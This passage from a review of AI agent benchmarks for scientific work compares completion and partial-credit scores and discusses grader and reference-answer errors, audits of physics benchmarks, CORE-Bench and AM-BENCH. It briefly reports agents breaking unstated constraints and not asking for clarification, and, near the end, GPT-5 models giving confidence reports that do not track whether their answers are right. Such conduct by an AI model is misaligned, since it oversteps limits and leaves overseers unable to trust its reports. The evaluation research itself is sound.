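| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 25.8 | 73 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are less than 4 points apart on partial credit and almost 27 points apart on completion. DeepSeek's failed attempts come slightly closer to success, but it fails nearly twice as often. A researcher who has to fix every failed attempt would notice the difference in failure rate much more than the difference in partial credit.

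All-or-nothing scores are also more vulnerable to grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejected 1 percent of correct answers, a partial-credit score would fall by about a point. With 16 criteria per task, however, about 15 percent of perfect attempts would fail. This is a risk in ARE-bench, where the graders are language models. Lin and colleagues had two models grade the same 9,874 items, and they agreed on 93 percent. In nearly all the disagreements, DeepSeek rejected work that Qwen accepted. The ranking of the tested models also changed slightly more between graders when scored by completion instead of partial credit.

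Completion rates depend on the choice of criteria, just as averages depend on the choice of weights. When Lin and colleagues counted only the stated deliverables and general professional standards, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each completed about 69 percent of tasks. When they added requirements from earlier in the project and from the existing files, the rates for the same work fell to 40, 32 and 28 percent. Under the shorter list, a task counted as complete if the agent had done what the latest request stated, even if that wasn't what the project needed.

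### Matching the measure to the claim

Anyone who claims that an agent can reproduce papers or finish research projects without help needs a full-completion rate. A partial-credit score below 100 percent can't support that claim. The claim also needs a description of the papers, because agents succeed on some and never on others.

The claim that an agent saves a scientist time needs different evidence. An incomplete reproduction can save weeks if the missing part is obvious and easy to add. Separate scores for method, code, data and validation are more useful for judging this than one average because they indicate where the agent usually goes wrong, but not which part of a particular reproduction is wrong. A scientist whose agent meets 93 percent of the criteria may still have to check everything to find the other 7 percent, and neither kind of score measures how long that takes.

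Partial credit is the better measure of progress from one model to the next while completion rates are near zero, provided that the criteria, weights and grader stay the same. It becomes less useful near the top of the scale, where agents differ mostly in how often they complete tasks. Comparing agents requires both measures because they can rank agents differently. For example, Qwen3.8-Max completes more tasks in ARE-bench than GLM-5.3-Flash but has a lower partial-credit score.

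Designers can avoid some of the trouble by deciding in advance which criteria the conclusion depends on and requiring agents to meet them. An agent could then miss a formatting requirement and still pass, but good documentation could not make up for a wrong central result. PhysClosureBench and FrontierPhysics work roughly this way. Publishing the marks for each criterion would also let readers apply their own weights and thresholds.

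A perfect score is only as informative as the criteria. One of the four projects that Li and colleagues' agent completed tested whether choosing background knowledge to suit the conversation helps a model recognise emotions in dialogue. The agent built the model, ran the comparisons and statistical tests, and met all 12 criteria. Yet the new model's accuracy score was between 0.000 and 0.066, depending on the random starting point, where 1 is perfect. The agent reported this openly, but a model that hardly works provides little evidence about whether the idea is any good.

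## When a low score reflects the test rather than the agent

A test can also fail agents that answer correctly. If the ecologist who sets the warbler task makes a mistake in her analysis and records a slope of 2.6, every agent that correctly finds 1.8 will fail. The case against agents rests largely on their failures, so it matters how many of those failures come from errors in the test.

### How a good answer fails

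When the reference answer is wrong, getting better at the task doesn't raise the score. Sous gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions. The question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the reference answer, −√2, must be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, and was marked wrong.

When a task omits information, the agent has to guess, and the grader may accept only one answer. A CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without giving the equation for it. Physicists use two conventions for the quantities involved, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

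Graders can also reject a correct answer because of its form. A problem in the benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compares how they are written, so it gave the model zero.

A weak harness leads a model to use poor methods. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied agents on CORE-Bench, where the task is to rerun a paper's published code and answer questions about the results. GPT-5.4 read its answer off a picture of a graph in 1 percent of runs in the Codex harness and 56 percent in a simpler one, CORE-Agent. Agents often turned to pictures after giving up on the paper's code, and when they did, they were right only about half the time.

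Time limits can fail an agent that has already done the work. In one of the same team's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed and fixed a program crash and computed the correct figure, but the 45-minute limit ran out before the harness collected the answer.

Faults like these can remain in a benchmark for years. Hu and colleagues judged that only someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics would recognize 150 of the 192 SciCode defects that caused correct solutions to be rejected. Weak agents also don't get far enough to encounter such faults.

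Such faults can create a gap between scores on steps and scores on whole problems, because one false rejection fails the whole problem. On the original SciCode, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2 percent of the sub-problems and 23.4 percent of the main problems, a gap of 35 points. After the repairs the gap was 6 points, so most of the original gap came from defects in the benchmark rather than from the model's inability to put the parts together.

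### An audit of six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Sous and a team of physicists, most of them at Yale, published an audit of six physics benchmarks. From four of the benchmarks, they collected 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, in some cases after five attempts. Doctoral students in physics then judged whether each failure came from the question or its reference answer, the grader, or the model. For the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, specialists reviewed both questions the model had passed and questions it had failed.

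The reviewers attributed 143 of the 250 failures to the question or reference answer, 95 to the grader, and only 12 to the model.

Assigning those labels took some judgement. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of the disagreements, both reviewers agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only over what was. Even if the model was at fault in all the other 22, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures. The reviewers had also seen an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have swayed some of them.

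This weakens one argument for step-level tests. Chen and colleagues reasoned that an agent can't do the whole project if it fails an essential step, but this reasoning holds only if the agent really failed the step.

The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores, in percent, before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
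| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

These increases don't all have the same cause. On PHYBench, the model went from about 27 accepted answers to about 79, mainly because the new grader recognized equivalent expressions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, and the score rose only because the team dropped 86 flawed questions, all of which the model had failed. Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but nobody checked the questions the model had passed. Some of those may be flawed too, and dropping them would lower the score a little.

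CritPt matters most to the critics' argument, because its low scores seemed to show that models can't handle whole research problems. The specialists had the time and expertise to check 56 of its 70 challenges. They found faults in 21, repaired 19 and excluded the other two, which left 54. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent, Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6. Artificial Analysis had previously reported 32.3, 28.6 and 17.7 percent on all 70.

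The repairs explain little of the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 challenges with their original wording under the team's own grading. The official solutions are secret, so specialists worked out new ones, and a language model compared the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran in Codex with tools, whereas the earlier ranking used no agent harness. Tools can't explain the whole rise, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled in the audit without them.

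The 14 missing challenges, which nobody reviewed, can't explain the difference either. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all of them, it would still have solved about 66 percent of the original 70, twice the reported figure.

The main risk is that the new solutions contain errors. Only one specialist worked on each problem, with AI assistance allowed, so a specialist who made the same mistake as the model would have accepted the model's answer. But Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 percent on that corrected version.

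The model's remaining mistakes often came from misjudging what a question covered. In one problem, it found three correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. In another, it combined the landing points of a projectile's fragments as if they had all landed at the same moment. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake in the attoclock task when it misjudged the range in which its approximation held.

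### Forty-nine calculations out of fifty

A month later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied.

One problem is based on a paper about a kind of five-dimensional black hole, and the agent has to find a characteristic time for the four-dimensional version. It has to locate the paper, adapt the equations, solve them numerically without failing at the points where they diverge, and extract the answer, but the prompt contains none of these steps. One of the paper's authors needed about a day, even with the old calculation available. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

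GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 46. Without web access, both solved 46. Each agent ran only once, with eight hours for most problems, so small differences in score mean little.

Astra initially appeared to have failed several more problems, but when the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched every corrected version. Two prompts left a convention open, so the team accepted each choice the agents had made. Checking answers marked wrong more closely than the others can inflate a score, but these answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a wrong one would rarely match by accident. A more serious worry is that some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the team couldn't rule out a leak.

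The problems are also harder to dismiss as prepared steps, because the agent had to find the literature, choose a method and carry it out. Those tasks are much of what critics say step tests leave out. But the contributors still supplied a precise question and knew it had an answer.

That help seems to make a big difference. On FrontierPhysics, the same model in the same harness got all the numbers right in only 39 percent of attempts, even before the manuscripts were graded. Those projects are much longer and usually require several results, so their size may explain some of the drop.

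Faults in the FrontierPhysics tasks probably explain little of the low score. Before You and colleagues accepted a task, its author had to run agents on it at least three times, and a specialist checked the runs for unfair tolerances and ambiguous wording. Physicists later blamed nine of Astra's failures on the task or the grading. Counting all nine as passes would raise Astra's pass rate at the setting they examined only from 15 to 20 percent.

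Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into something computable. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they suggest tend to be about dull details. They say they can't quantify this. Sous reports that agents built on GPT models failed to fully solve any of several open problems in theoretical physics, although similar set-ups have succeeded on open problems in mathematics.

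### CORE-Bench from 21 to 100 percent

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is close to a controlled test of the critics' first two premises. Its questions cover the results of 90 papers with public code, such as a model's accuracy at a certain point in training. The questions are the same at all three difficulty levels, and only the help given to the agent changes. The table gives the first results on the 45 test papers, in percent, for two models in the CORE-Agent harness.

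| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers | 60.0 | 44.4 |
| Medium | A recipe that rebuilds the software environment, with instructions | Run it and find the answers | 57.8 | 32.6 |
| Hard | The code and its README file | Install the software, work out the command, run it and find the answers | 21.5 | 16.3 |

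GPT-4o's score fell about 2 points when it had to run a prepared command, and another 36 when it had to install the software and work out the command itself. A reader who took the Medium score as GPT-4o's ability to rerun a paper's code would have overestimated it almost threefold. The harness's hints differed slightly between levels, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop.

Agents that failed were usually stuck on the same installation problem. The $4 spending limit per task wasn't the main obstacle. When the researchers raised it to $10 on the training papers, GPT-4o's score rose from 26 to 31 percent and GPT-4o mini's didn't improve.

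By late 2025, the harness had become the bigger obstacle. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's team, compares four models in two harnesses on the Hard level. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the same scores to two decimal places.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
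| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Opus 4.5 looked worse than its predecessor in CORE-Agent but far better in Claude Code. The team wasn't sure why, but suggested that the newer models were better tuned to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models now hindered them.

The grading was also at fault. Siegel and colleagues had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer in the range

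x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where x̄ is the average of the runs, s is their standard deviation, n is 3 and t is about 4.3. This allows for results that vary from run to run. But only 17 of the 181 questions have such results. For other numerical answers, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single number, so an agent could fail because of a rounding difference many decimal places down. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading.

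The team regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and removed one task whose data had disappeared from the internet, which raised the model's score from 78 to 95 percent. Adding eight correct answers to the original 35 of 45 and dropping one task would give 43 of 44, or 98 percent. But the leaderboard's 95.5 percent is 42 of 44, which matches the post's statement that two tasks still failed. The discrepancy may be because Opus 4.5 had originally passed the removed task.

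In a fuller check, Nadgir and colleagues identified 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could answer without reproducing anything. Four tasks had both problems. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's usual order of colours. In other tasks, the answer was already in a file. The old scores had therefore been too low on some tasks and possibly too high on others.

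The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, leaving 39 in the new version. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent in Codex but only 51 percent in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting, so CORE-Agent was the best harness for Claude Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. Two agents also solved all of 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

These scores apply to papers whose code is known to work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes CORE-Bench for taking its papers from Code Ocean, a site where researchers share code that others can run. Kohler and colleagues' 48 social science papers had passed a similar check. Ordinary papers are harder to reproduce. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues analysed, experts could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and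 data. CORE-Bench also excludes code that takes more than 45 minutes to run and requires agents to reproduce only a few results from each paper.

### The same tasks with less information

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information more systematically, although their 48 tasks are everyday computer work, such as setting file permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the average results in percent.

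| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The grader applied the complete version's requirements to all seven versions, so these figures don't prove that agents fail without a full specification. With the constraints missing, agents finished as many tasks as before but scored zero because they broke rules that nobody had told them about. In one task, the complete prompt asks for the number of lines in a file, while the version without a goal names the file but doesn't say what to produce. Counting the words would be a reasonable response to that version, and a person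 would probably fail too.

The ambiguous versions are a fairer test, since the agent has several candidates to investigate. Agents processed about 70 percent more text in these versions than with complete instructions, apparently because they were comparing sources. They still succeeded far less often, though the five-minute limit on each run may have cut some searches short.

A sensible agent would sometimes stop and ask, but nobody replied to the agents in this study. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by taking each run in which an agent asked a question and replacing its score with that agent's average on the complete version. When the instructions omitted the goal, this adjustment raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent, still less than half the rate with complete instructions. The low score was therefore partly due to the lack of replies and partly due to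 agents not asking when they should have.

Missing information also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna came first and second on the complete tasks, but were the bottom two of the five models on average across the other versions of the tasks.

### Handing over one stage

Defenders of step-level tests can also argue that many scientists don't want to hand over a whole project. In *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, AI Snake Oil's launch post for CORE-Bench, the benchmark's designers dismissed automating all of science as out of reach, but thought AI could save a lot of time on well-scoped tasks such as rerunning a paper's code. A whole-project score may be far too pessimistic for someone who wants that kind of help.

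In the fly study, for example, Claude Code and Codex always failed the whole pipeline but always passed keypoint tracking as a single stage. A biologist who needs only a keypoint model would learn more from the second result. Likewise, a theorist with a well-defined calculation to delegate would learn more from Astra's 98 percent on TheoPhysEval than from its 23 percent pass rate on FrontierPhysics.

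The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, in which five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers by running the original code. They worked alone in 25 sessions and with GPT-5.4 in Codex in another 25. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long, and five of the solo sessions hit the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with the agent did. The researchers most often credited the agent with setting up the software and running the code, the work that separates CORE-Bench's Hard level from the easier ones.

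At the same reasoning setting, this agent had solved 97 percent of the revised CORE-Bench tasks. In the experiment, it finished 19 of 25 sessions, or 76 percent, without help. The step score was a good sign that the agent would be useful, but a weaker sign that it could work unsupervised. The participants were also authors of the study, and the papers had to have available data and code that would run in under 45 minutes. Nobody has yet checked whether a step score predicts this kind of use better than a whole-project score, because that would require both scores for the same agents and a record of how they helped real scientists.

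The defence also depends on the scientist's request being as complete as the benchmark's, and real requests often aren't. In ARE-bench, three models' completion rates fell from about 69 percent to 40 percent or less once the graders counted requirements that the latest request didn't state. Scientists need to know how an agent performs when requirements are left unstated, but a score on fully specified steps is closer to the higher figure.

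The score also has to measure the stage in question alone, because an average across stages can hide those the agent always fails, as it did in the fly study.

A scientist who delegates this stage can expect a correct result most of the time, but still has to find the failures because the agent can't reliably point them out. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five versions of GPT-5 in Codex how confident they were in their CORE-Bench answers, the average confidence was 32 percent, although 93 percent of the runs had passed. No model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.
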